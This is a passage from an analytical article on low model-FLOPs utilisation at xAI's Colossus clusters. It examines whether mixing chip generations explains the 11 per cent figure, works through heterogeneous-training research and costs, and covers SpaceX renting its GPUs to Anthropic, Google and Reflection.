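For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs on H800s, with a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and an MFU of 25 per cent, takes about 1.12 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and an MFU of mostly 15 to 35 per cent for the main training. The same run would cost $1.2 million at $1.50 and 35 per cent, and $5.6 million at $3.00 and 15 per cent.

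MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because its video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the estimated training cost, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent, because its reported spending covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns.

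Despite these uncertainties, final runs were clearly a minority of the spending at all three companies. Whether this is true of xAI is unknown. OpenAI is the only one of the three at the frontier, and its figure is from 2024, before reinforcement learning became such a large part of training.

If every GPU-hour costs the same, final runs' share of spending is also their share of GPU time, and so their weight in the average MFU. The table assumes final runs reach 40 per cent MFU and shows the average for all research computing at different MFUs for the other work.

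| MFU of all other research work | Average with OpenAI's 9.6% share | Average with MiniMax's 22.6% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 20% | 22% | 25% |
| 30% | 31% | 32% |

With OpenAI's split, a developer whose final runs reached an excellent 40 per cent and whose other work ran at 8 per cent would still average only 11 per cent. The memo is therefore equally compatible with a well-tuned main run at xAI and a poorly tuned one.

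Final runs also account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. In the table's second row, OpenAI's final runs would use 9.6 per cent of the GPU time but perform 30 per cent of the useful FLOPs. Denain and Wu make the same point because they expect experiments to have a lower MFU, but they give no figures.

### Google's measure for a whole fleet

Google has published a method that separates these losses. Wongpanich and colleagues at Google describe it in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) and call the result ML Productivity Goodput. It is the product of three fractions:

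- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's total chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need. If a job needs 1,000 chips and has only 999, none of them count.
- Runtime goodput is the job's effective training time, as a share of the time in which it has all its chips.
- Program goodput is the time the job's calculations would take at the chips' peak speed, divided by the time they actually take.

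Program goodput is similar to MFU. Google calculates the ideal time from the program as it stands before it is optimised by the compiler, the software that translates it for the chip. If the compiler then removes some of the work, the score rises, whereas a measure that counted only the operations the chip performed might not change.

The three hypothetical fleets below all have an overall score of about 11 per cent, but for different reasons.

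| Fleet | Scheduling | Runtime | Program | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow software | 95% | 90% | 13% | 11% |
| Frequent failures | 90% | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| Many unused chips | 31% | 90% | 40% | 11% |

The owner of the fleet with slow software needs better programs, and buying more chips would mostly add to the waste. The owner of the fleet with frequent failures needs faster recovery and more reliable machines. The owner of the unused chips could rent them out at once. If xAI had published its figure in this form, readers could tell which of these problems it had.

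Google doesn't appear to have published a current score for its whole fleet, so its method can't show whether Google does better than xAI.

### Why surveys of cloud GPUs are a poor guide

Surveys of GPUs that ordinary companies rent from cloud providers often find very low utilisation, but they usually measure the share of time a GPU is busy. By that measure, a GPU at 11 per cent is idle 89 per cent of the time. xAI's 11 per cent is MFU, and it is a mistake to read it the same way.

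Ordinary companies also use GPUs differently from frontier developers. A company may rent eight for a customer-service chatbot to handle the busiest hour of the day, so most are nearly idle at night. Another may leave a GPU assigned to an analyst who uses it for an hour a week. These companies can save money by sharing GPUs or renting fewer. Neither would help a developer whose 100,000 GPUs are all waiting for the same network transfer.

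A utilisation figure can be hard to interpret if nobody defines it. *The Truth About GPU Utilization*, by Rickard, quotes the resignation letter of John Carmack, a programmer who left Meta in 2022 and complained of seeing "a 5% GPU utilization number in production". The figure could mean the share of time the GPUs were busy or the share of their peak speed they reached, and "production" suggests that they were serving Meta's products. Rickard thinks that most organisations use less than half of their computing resources, but names training jobs as an exception.

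## Do mixed chip generations slow training?

Mixing chip generations slows a training run if every chip gets the same amount of work, because the fast chips sit idle in every step until the slow ones finish. At Colossus 1, this would reduce the cluster's speed by between an eighth and a sixth, which is far too little to explain an MFU of 11 per cent. Developers can avoid most of the loss by giving the fast chips more work, or by running a separate job on each generation.

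### Mirae's explanation

The idea that mixed chips caused xAI's low utilisation comes from Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank. It published its analysis in May 2026, just after Anthropic leased Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* passed the argument on to a wider audience. It goes like this:

1. xAI built Colossus 1 in a hurry and installed whichever NVIDIA chips it could get. The site therefore has three types: about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s.
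2. In synchronous training, no GPU can begin the next step until all of them have finished the current one.
3. The GB200s finish first and wait for the H100s.
4. As a result, xAI used only 11 per cent of its computing power. It moved its training to Colossus 2, which has only Blackwell chips, and rented out Colossus 1 for inference, where the chips don't have to keep in step.

Mirae had a financial interest in SpaceX's share sale. SpaceX's June filing lists it as one of the joint book-running managers, the banks that sell the new shares to investors. Blaming the chip mix suits a bank selling the shares, because it implies that the problem had already been solved with Colossus 2. That is a good reason to check the numbers, although the explanation could still be right and Mirae may not yet have had the role when it published its analysis.

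### What equal work would cost

Suppose each of the 220,000 GPUs gets an equal share of every training step. The Hoppers (H100s and H200s) have a dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s each. A GB200 GPU has about 2,500, but if it does no more work per step than a Hopper, it contributes only 989. The most the cluster can do is:

220,000 × 989 = 217.6 million TFLOP/s

The combined peak of all the chips is:

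200,000 × 989 + 20,000 × 2,500 = 247.8 million TFLOP/s

The cluster can therefore reach at most 88 per cent of its combined peak. A run with an MFU of 40 per cent on identical chips would reach 35 per cent on this cluster.

The same calculation works for any mix of two chip types. If f is the fast chips' share of the total number and r is how many times faster they are:

ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 + f × (r − 1))

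For the GB200 and the H100, r is 2.53 in both BF16 and FP8, so the number format makes no difference here.

| Cluster | Share of fast chips | Ceiling with equal work | A 40% MFU falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 with 20,000 GB200s | 9% | 88% | 35% |
| Colossus 1 with 30,000 GB200s | 13% | 83% | 33% |
| Both Colossus sites in April 2026, as one cluster | 56% | 54% | 22% |
| Nearly all GB200s, with a few H100s | almost 100% | 40% | 16% |

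The second row is probably more accurate than the first, because its combined peak matches the 276,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the site.

The last row shows the worst possible case, in which a few H100s slow down a huge number of GB200s. A run that would reach an MFU of 40 per cent on identical chips still reaches 16 per cent. The difference in rated speed between these two chips therefore can't reduce MFU from 40 per cent to 11, whatever the proportions. For Colossus 1 to end up at 11 per cent, the run would have had to reach only about 13 per cent on identical chips, so most of the shortfall would have another cause.

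If the difference in speed is fixed, a cluster of 2,200 chips has the same 88 per cent ceiling as a cluster of 220,000 with the same proportions, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to call this effect "exponential" at 220,000 chips. Breakdowns and faulty slow machines become more frequent as a cluster grows, but they also affect clusters of identical chips.

### Why the fleet's average points elsewhere

The 11 per cent figure probably doesn't refer to Colossus 1 alone. Press accounts such as Digital Citizen's *xAI reportedly uses only a small part of its huge NVIDIA GPU* apply it to the whole fleet, which is more than twice the size of Colossus 1.

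This matters because the rest of the fleet was not mixed in any way that affects rated training speed. The GB200s and GB300s at Colossus 2 have the same dense peak, and in early April 2026 they provided about two thirds of the fleet's combined peak. Suppose Colossus 1 did no useful work at all. For the whole fleet to average 11 per cent, the MFU at Colossus 2 would have been:

11 ÷ 0.67 = 16 per cent

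Any useful work at Colossus 1 would make that figure lower. If the average dates from before the GB300s were running, the limit rises to 22 per cent, and it would be higher still if xAI counted every GPU equally instead of weighting it by peak speed. But on the most natural reading, a site with only Blackwells also had low utilisation, which mixed chips in another building can't explain.

If the 11 per cent instead came from one training run at Colossus 1, this test doesn't apply, but the ceiling of 83 to 88 per cent does.

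It's also unclear whether xAI ever ran one job on all three chip types. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) call Colossus 1 a single coherent cluster, so the network may have allowed it. In February 2025 xAI reported jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, but that was five months before Musk reported any GB200s at the site.

Tom's Hardware expects that uniform chips could in theory raise Colossus 2's utilisation above the 40 per cent or more that it attributes to Meta and Google. Uniform chips help, but they don't guarantee utilisation that high: Beam reached 21 per cent on identical GB300s.

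YK Research's *SpaceX–Anthropic Colossus 1 Lease* (2026), an anonymous web page that draws on an excerpt from Mirae's note, adds two more causes. One is network delay, which grows when more than 100,000 GPUs exchange gradients. The other is immature software for Blackwell chips. Both are plausible, but neither depends on mixing chip generations. A uniform cluster of the same size would have the same network delay, and immature Blackwell software would do more harm at Colossus 2, where every GPU is a Blackwell.

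### What the ratio of peak speeds leaves out

Mirae's argument is stronger than the simple calculation suggests, because chips of different generations differ in more than peak speed.

If engineers use one layout for the whole cluster, for example, they have to split the model finely enough to fit the H100s, which have less than half the memory of a GB200 GPU. The GB200s then exchange more data than they would with a layout of their own.

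The NVLink domains also differ in size. A layout designed for a GB200 rack would send much of an MoE model's expert traffic over the slower network between servers if it ran on H100s. A layout designed for eight GPUs avoids this but makes little use of the rack's larger NVLink domain.

Even H100s and H200s can run at different speeds, because the H200's memory is 1.43 times as fast. If memory limits an H100 for a quarter of each step, an H200 finishes the same work in 92.5 per cent of the time (0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 1.43), then waits for the H100.

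Software can matter more than any of these. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, because the software was still maturing and the racks were not reliable enough. Colossus 1 had received its first GB200s the month before. If xAI added them to a large run then, any failure in a GB200 rack could have stopped 200,000 working Hoppers too. Engineers also have to write and tune programs for both generations.

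An experiment in China shows that peak speed can be misleading. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four types of accelerator, which they call A, B, C and D without naming the makers. They first tested each type separately, on 256 chips.

| Chip | Peak speed relative to an NVIDIA A100 | Memory (GB) | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 | 136.9 |
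| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 | 143.7 |
| C | less than 0.5 times | 32 | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 | 99.5 |

Chip D has at least 1.5 times the peak speed of chip B, but B trained the model 44 per cent faster. D has so little memory that the researchers had to move some data to the server's ordinary memory and split each matrix across eight chips.

Tang and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring these differences. They combined 384 A chips with 1,024 B chips and divided the model evenly among the pipeline stages. Each training step took 26 per cent longer than when they adapted the division to the chips. The two types are almost equally fast on their own, so the formula above predicts a loss of only about 4 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the adapted run may have been faster than the two groups would have been separately. Still, it suggests that a poor layout can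 slow training several times as much as the difference in chip speed does.

So the true loss at Colossus 1 could have been well above 12 to 17 per cent if xAI used one layout for everything. But these other effects would have had to remove another two thirds of the speed to bring 35 per cent down to 11, and nobody has published a measurement showing that they did.

### Joining Colossus 1 to newer sites

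Mixed chips would have been a much bigger problem if xAI had trained one model across several sites. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that this was the plan. SpaceX wanted to combine Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than 10 miles away, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, The Next Web's summary of the report. Slow links and an ageing network were the main obstacles, and the mix of chips made things worse. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but their account is more specific than Mirae's and fits the arithmetic better.

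In April 2026, Colossus 2 alone had a peak of 550 million TFLOP/s (220,000 GPUs at 2,500 TFLOP/s each). If xAI had added all of Colossus 1 and given every GPU equal work, the slowest chips would have limited each GPU to 989 TFLOP/s. The maximum for all 450,000 GPUs would have been 445 million TFLOP/s, so training would have been 19 per cent slower than on Colossus 2 alone, even with a perfect network.

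If the software had divided work in proportion to speed, the joint cluster could have reached 823 million TFLOP/s, about 50 per cent more than Colossus 2 alone. Whether adding an old site speeds up or slows down training therefore depends largely on how well the software divides the work.

### Unequal batches

The simplest way to divide the work is to give fast chips more text. Suppose that each copy of the model runs on one type of chip, and that every copy uses the same number of GPUs:

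1. The engineers measure how long each chip type takes to process one text.
2. They divide the batch in proportion to speed. If a copy on H100s gets 16 texts, a copy on GB200s gets 40.
3. The copies process their texts and finish at almost the same time. At their rated speeds, the GB200s would wait for about 1 per cent of the step.
4. Each copy calculates the average gradient for its own texts. Before combining these averages, the software multiplies each one by the copy's number of texts, and it divides the sum by the total number of texts. Without this weighting, a text on an H100 copy would influence the model 2.5 times as much as a text on a GB200 copy.

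With this division, Colossus 1 could in principle reach more than 99 per cent of its combined peak.

The method works less well if each copy of the model gets only a few texts per step, because software normally assigns whole texts. If a copy on H100s gets one text, a copy on GB200s can process two without delaying the others, but not three, so the GB200s are idle for about a fifth of each step. This constrains very large clusters, where developers already struggle to give every copy enough text.

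The October 2026 paper *ETH* extends this approach by proposing several independent pipelines, each with its own combination of chips and its own layout. Each pipeline gets a different share of the batch so that they all finish together. One pipeline could, for example, have only GB200s while another combines GB200s with H100s. The number of possible combinations makes this difficult, because the software has to choose the chips, layout and share of the batch for every pipeline.

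### Unequal pipeline stages

Engineers can also use different chips for the same copy of the model and give the fast ones more layers. If a 70-layer model is split into 35 layers on a stage of H100s and 35 on a stage with the same number of GB200s, the GB200s finish in 40 per cent of the H100s' time and then sit idle. If the H100s have 20 layers and the GB200s have 50, both stages take about the same time, and the pipeline runs 1.75 times as fast.

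The GB200s may run short of memory, because they now hold 2.5 times as many layers as the H100s but have only 2.3 times as much memory per GPU. The engineers might have to move a few layers back to the H100s or recompute some intermediate results instead of storing them.

Tang and colleagues put the chips with the most memory at the beginning of the pipeline, where memory needs are greatest. The first stage starts on new portions of the batch before the backward pass for earlier portions reaches it, so it has to store intermediate results for many portions at once. The last stage can begin the backward pass almost immediately, so it stores much less.

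Their software chooses a layout in three steps:

1. It measures how long each type of chip takes for one layer, with and without recomputation and with different ways of splitting the matrices.
2. It goes through the possible layouts. For each one, it assigns layers so that the stages take about equally long and checks that everything fits into memory.
3. It estimates the time for a training step and picks the fastest layout.

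The estimate in the third step is roughly:

step time = number of portions × time per portion in the slowest stage + time per portion in all the other stages + time for the update

The first term usually dominates because a step has many portions. This is why a single overloaded stage does so much damage.

*Zorse* (2025) points out that if each stage uses only one type of chip, every additional type needs at least one stage of its own, and more stages mean more idle time while the pipeline fills and empties. Current models also have relatively few layers, which makes it hard to balance many stages. With eight layers in a stage, for instance, moving one layer changes the stage's work by about 12 per cent. *Zorse* therefore recommends that software also be able to combine different GPUs within a stage and balance the work between them.

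### One generation per job

A developer can avoid the problem by running each synchronous job on a single chip generation. At Colossus 1, xAI could have trained a large model on the 200,000 Hopper GPUs and used the GB200s for experiments, smaller models or inference. No chip would then have waited for one of another generation, and each job could have used the layout and software best suited to its chips.

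Reinforcement learning makes it easier to mix chip generations because most of the GPUs only produce attempts. A developer could use one chip generation to produce attempts and another for the learning steps. The two groups still have to work at compatible speeds, but the developer can adjust the number of chips in each.

Running separate jobs on each generation has the disadvantage that the largest job can't use the whole cluster. The Hoppers provide 80 per cent of Colossus 1's combined peak performance if there are 20,000 GB200s, and 73 per cent if there are 30,000. A mixed run that gave every GPU equal work could reach 88 or 83 per cent. Adding the GB200s would have made a single run only 10 to 15 per cent faster, even if nothing went wrong, and they could have done about 2.5 times as much work on their own jobs as they added to that run. Mixing also complicates the software, so separate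 jobs look like the better choice for this site.

This option is also the main reason to doubt that the chip mix forced xAI to accept a low MFU. If mixing had been the main problem, xAI could have fixed it by changing which chips it assigned to each job.

### Experiments on mixed clusters

Research on mixed training has mostly used small clusters. Metis, a system that Um, Oh and colleagues presented in 2024, searches for good layouts on combinations of NVIDIA's T4, P100 and V100, all much older than the H100. According to Tang and colleagues, Metis needs ten minutes to find a layout for 64 chips of two types. Ten minutes would be acceptable for a single search, but the number of possible layouts grows very quickly with cluster size.

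H2's own search took 12 seconds for 1,408 chips of two types. It is faster partly because it considers fewer possibilities. It normally gives all stages with the same type of chip the same settings, although it can split a large group into smaller ones and adjust them separately.

Tang and colleagues then trained their 100-billion-parameter model on mixed clusters. They compared each cluster's speed with the total speed of its chips when each type trained separately.

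| Chips | Total | Batch in the mixed run (million tokens) | Speed compared with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 each of A, B and C | 768 | 6 | 109% |
| 256 each of A, B and C | 768 | 2 | 90% |
| 256 each of A, B, C and D | 1,024 | 8 | 104% |
| 256 each of A, B, C and D | 1,024 | 2 | 77% |

These are good results for such different chips. Chip B is three times as fast as chip C on this model, a bigger difference than that between the rated speeds of a GB200 and an H100. If every chip had been given equal work, the 768-chip cluster would have reached at most 42 per cent of its chips' combined speed.

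A mixed cluster can train faster than its separate groups combined because each type of chip can do the work that suits it. Chip B is slightly faster than A but has less memory, so on its own it has to recompute intermediate results or split its matrices more finely. In the mixed cluster, A runs the early stages, which need the most memory, and B avoids that extra work. In larger tests with only these two types, on 1,408 and 2,432 chips, the best mixed run was 16 per cent faster than the separate groups combined.

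The chip mix is probably not the main cause of the apparently worse results with the small batch. Each group had a batch of 2 million tokens when it ran separately, but in these tests three or four groups shared a batch of that size. Suppose each group of 256 chips has 16 pipeline stages and four copies of the model. Each copy then gets about 128 texts, and the chips are idle 10 per cent of the time. Joining three groups end to end makes a pipeline of 48 stages. Idle time rises to 27 per cent with the same batch, but is only 11 per cent with three times the batch. A larger cluster of identical chips would have a similar problem if the batch didn't grow.

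The researchers also tested other parts of their system by switching them off, but none mattered as much as the uneven division of layers. Sending data between unlike chips through the servers' CPUs and ordinary network software, instead of directly, added 10 per cent to the time each step took. A less efficient way of passing results between stages with different layouts added 5 per cent.

Chips from different makers need different software and can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so Tang and colleagues had to check every type against an A100. Over 300 training steps, the loss differed by 0.4 to 1.2 per cent on average. Colossus 1 would have avoided much of this work because it mixed NVIDIA generations, which share most of their software.

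The bigger uncertainty is whether H2's results hold for larger clusters, since its largest test had about 1 per cent as many chips as Colossus 1. H2's tests also used a dense model, so they don't show how well the method handles the traffic to and from the experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model.

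## Why do developers move training from one site to another?

Developers usually move training because a newer site can run a bigger job than the old one. They start the next model at the new site and rarely move one that is partly trained. They then use the old chips for inference or smaller experiments or, in xAI's case, rent them to competitors. A developer can also spread one run over several sites, but this requires either very fast links between them or a training method that has little public evidence of working at frontier scale.

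### From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

xAI trained two major versions of Grok at Colossus 1. Grok 2 came out in August 2024, before the first 100,000 H100s were running. Grok 3 followed in February 2025, and xAI said it had trained it on the new cluster. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI used the expanded cluster of 200,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning. It is less clear where it trained the smaller updates after that.

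By May 2026, SpaceX had shifted its own training to Colossus 2 and was ready to rent out Colossus 1, according to a Reuters report cited in The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска*. SpaceX partly confirmed this in its stock-market filing of 20 May, which described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The first GPUs at that site were running by October 2025, so xAI switched at some point in the following seven months.

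### Renting to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX signed its first contracts with Anthropic on 3 May 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it was taking all of Colossus 1. It soon added part of Colossus 2, which brought the total to about 325,000 GPUs. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the chips.

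Anthropic wanted the chips for inference. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold, and users were complaining about usage limits and outages, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. When it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying customers. Tom Brown, the co-founder in charge of computing, wrote that Anthropic would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days, Techopedia reports. His statement covers only the first use of the site, and Anthropic may have trained models there since.

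Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that on 5 June Google agreed to rent about 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. If SpaceX had not delivered them all by the end of September, it had one more month before Google could cancel or take fewer chips for a lower fee. Reflection, the developer of Beam, became the third customer later in June.

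| Customer | GPUs | Site | Monthly fee | Earliest 90-day notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | about 325,000 | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | Not published | Not published | about $3.1 billion from December 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Google | about 110,000 | Mainly Colossus 2 | $920 million from October 2026 | After 31 December 2026 |
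| Reflection | GB300s, number not published | Colossus 2 | $150 million from July 2026 | Not published |

Google pays about $11.50 per GPU per hour, more than twice Anthropic's June price of about $5.30. Much of the difference comes from the chips, as most of Anthropic's were H100s and H200s. If all of Google's are Blackwells, Google pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour and Anthropic about $3.20. Anthropic also took over an entire ageing site, which may have got it a discount.

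### What has changed since October

Anthropic's rent has more than doubled. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's June filing with the one Anthropic made before its own share sale in October. By the time of Anthropic's filing, the two companies had amended their agreements several times, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total by some point in 2029.

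Neither company has published the number of GPUs this buys. The increase of $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 220,000 more at Google's price per GPU, or about 310,000 Blackwells at Anthropic's June price per H100-equivalent. Including the GPUs already rented to Anthropic and Google, customers would then have 650,000 to 750,000, about half of the 1.44 million that SpaceX planned to own by the end of 2026. These estimates are rough because SpaceX may also have raised the price of the chips that Anthropic was already renting.

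The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either company can leave with 90 days' notice after the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. On 11 November, an account on X claimed that Anthropic had told analysts the contract would not run beyond the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), and Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later he said that Anthropic wanted much more, perhaps another 10 GW. That figure deserves some scepticism until there is a contract, because he was talking about a customer that had just been rumoured to be leaving.

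Google may have received fewer chips than planned. The New York Times put its payments at about $800 million a month instead of $920 million, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* says the reason is unclear. If Google used its right to a proportional reduction, $800 million a month would pay for about 96,000 GPUs.

Renting out AI compute has become a large part of SpaceX's business. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it brings in more than half of the company's revenue, but IBTimes UK attributes that share to the whole AI division, which also includes Grok and X. In the third quarter, about $5 billion, or 34.5 per cent of revenue, came from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

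### Why SpaceX moved and why it rented

The move to Colossus 2 and the decision to rent out Colossus 1 need separate explanations. Size alone explains the move. In April 2026, Colossus 2 had twice the combined peak of Colossus 1, and SpaceX was about to double the site again. Even with 230,000 identical H100s, Colossus 1 would have been much smaller, and xAI would still have had good reason to train its largest model elsewhere.

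Electricity limits how far an old site can catch up with a newer one. Colossus 1 has about 500 MW for everything, including cooling, while Colossus 2 could already run about 946 MW of computers by the summer. xAI could have replaced the H100s at Colossus 1 with GB300s, but each GB300 needs 2,000 W, so the roughly 300 MW available for servers would power only about 150,000.

The larger NVLink domains at Colossus 2 also help, especially with very big models. SpaceX expects its next models to reach "multiple trillions of parameters". At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with three trillion takes 48 TB of memory, not counting intermediate results. Holding that much takes 75 H100 servers or three GB300 racks, so much more of the traffic can stay on NVLink with the GB300 racks.

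None of this explains why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, because it could have used the older chips to serve Grok's users or run experiments. The simplest explanation is that it had more chips than it could use well. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) quotes SpaceX describing the contract as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* cites a New York Times report that xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. It's unclear whether that figure refers to idle chips or to slow programs, so it can't be compared directly with the 11 per cent MFU of spring 2026.

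According to Ludlow (2026), in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, the links between Colossus 1 and the other sites in the failed three-campus plan proved too slow, and SpaceX then decided that Colossus 1 was worth more to other companies. This explains why Colossus 1 was spare, but not the rentals at Colossus 2.

The same problem is more serious for the theory that mixed chips made Colossus 1 useless for training, because SpaceX also rented out GPUs at Colossus 2. Every chip there is a Blackwell, the kind SpaceX was using to train Grok 5. Anthropic's June contract included about 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, and Wccftech links the Google and Reflection deals to that site too. Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, estimates that customers had about 40 per cent of the site's 550,000 GPUs. With Epoch AI's lower count of 440,000 for mid-June, the share would be nearly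 half.

SpaceX also had a strong financial motive. Its AI division earned $818 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion. Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month added $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the division's first-quarter revenue. SpaceX signed the Anthropic contract 17 days before it published its filing, and announced the Google deal a week before its final prospectus. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*, reports that analysts were pressing the company to justify its valuation.

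The listing probably affected the timing, but it can't explain why SpaceX enlarged the Anthropic deal months later. By August, Musk was telling his engineers that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores, and he temporarily renamed their group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". The message may have been partly a taunt to make them work harder. Still, SpaceX had spent $7.7 billion on the division's buildings and equipment in the first quarter alone, and renting out compute was a quicker way to recover that money than selling Grok.

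SpaceX seems to want the option of moving its own work back to Colossus 1. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if Anthropic left, it could easily give the chips to other customers or use them for its own models. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short notice period, which it would have had less reason to do if it considered Colossus 1 useless for its own work.

### Moves at OpenAI and Anthropic

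OpenAI mostly added sites rather than moving between them. According to Microsoft, OpenAI trained GPT-4 at Microsoft's data centres near Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it agreed to let OpenAI rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Oracle delivered the first GB200 racks to Abilene that June, and in July OpenAI said it had begun early training and inference there.

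Like xAI's, OpenAI's new site had newer chips, larger NVLink domains and room for far more power. But OpenAI kept its old supplier, and in October 2025 it committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. xAI owned Colossus 1 and could rent the whole site to a rival, but OpenAI had no such site because Microsoft and Oracle own the hardware. When a tenant moves its training, the landlord may have to find new customers for the old building, unless the tenant's contract commits it to keep paying.

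Anthropic spreads its work across several suppliers. It named Amazon its main training partner in 2024 and has trained and served models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars* reports that Anthropic's October filing lists at least $110 billion of commitments to Amazon up to 2036, as well as Google's TPUs and agreements with Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD. Infobae reports that the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled, even if Anthropic doesn't use all the capacity.

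If demand falls or cheaper TPUs arrive, Anthropic can therefore give up SpaceX's NVIDIA capacity in Memphis first. It can do this only because it already has software for all three chip families. A developer that had written all its software for one type of chip would have to wait for more of that type or spend months adapting its programs.

### What a move costs

Moving the model takes little time. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 TB if it holds the parameters, a more precise copy of them and the optimiser's two running averages. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 19 minutes. Twenty trillion tokens of training text, at four bytes each, come to 80 TB and take less than two hours. A video collection of 10 petabytes would take more than nine days, so engineers would copy it before the move.

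The software takes longer. A checkpoint consists of thousands of slices, one for each GPU or group of GPUs in the old layout. If the new site has domains of 72 GPUs instead of eight, engineers will want a different layout, so they have to recombine the slices and divide them again. They also have to restore the exact position in the training data, or they will train the model on some texts twice and skip others.

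When developers move between generations of NVIDIA chips, most programs still run but need new tuning. Moving to another maker's chips requires new versions of the most important programs and careful checks of the results, because errors can be subtle. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's inference software made Claude's answers worse for some users. One fault on its TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another came from the TPU compiler, which ran some calculations at a different precision from the rest, and this sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. Users noticed these faults and complained, but a similar fault in training could slightly damage a model for weeks before anyone saw it.

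The biggest cost of moving is probably the time that expensive new chips spend idle or running badly. New clusters have more hardware faults, and some problems, like Lablup's overwhelmed storage system, appear only at full size. At Google's rent, each month a developer spends getting 110,000 Blackwells working properly costs it about $920 million in rent it could have earned.

The best time to move is at the start of a new model. The engineers have no checkpoint to convert, can choose the model's size and layout to suit the new racks, and can keep the old cluster working while they test the new one. xAI did roughly this with Grok 5.

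### One run over several sites

A developer can also keep the old site and join it to the new one. Google trained the largest version of Gemini this way in 2023. Each pod of 4,096 TPUs did part of the work, and pods in several data centres exchanged gradients over Google's network after every step. Google reported an effective training time of 97 per cent, so a run spread over several buildings can still be reliable. Google hasn't published how far apart the buildings were.

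OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once because the run needed more chips than one cluster could provide. Microsoft is building for the same purpose over longer distances. In November 2025, it announced a dedicated fibre network between two of its "Fairwater" sites, one near Atlanta and one in Wisconsin, about 1,100 km apart, and said that a single training job would be able to use both. The announcement describes what the network is designed for, and isn't evidence of the utilisation such a job would reach.

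Developers usually keep at least one complete copy of the model at each site, so that only gradients have to travel between sites. Splitting one copy between the two Fairwater sites would be far slower, because light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel 1,100 km through fibre. In an MoE model with 60 expert layers, tokens go to their experts and back in both the forward and backward passes, which makes 240 trips. If the experts were at the other site, distance alone would add 1.3 seconds for every portion of the batch.

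Suppose instead that two sites each hold complete copies of a model with a trillion parameters, and that a training step takes 20 seconds:

1. The GPUs at each site first average their gradients among themselves. Each site then has one gradient for every parameter.
2. At two bytes per number, that is 2 TB, or 16 terabits. Each site has to send this much to the other in every step.
3. Spread evenly over 20 seconds, the traffic is 800 gigabits per second in each direction.
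4. Gradients become available only during the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of the step. To hide almost the whole transfer behind computation, the link needs about 1.2 terabits per second.

That is surprisingly little traffic. A single GB300 GPU has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection outside its rack, and one pair of modern optical fibres can carry many terabits per second. The first step keeps the traffic low. If each site had 100 copies of the model and each copy exchanged its gradients with the other site separately, traffic would average 80 terabits per second.

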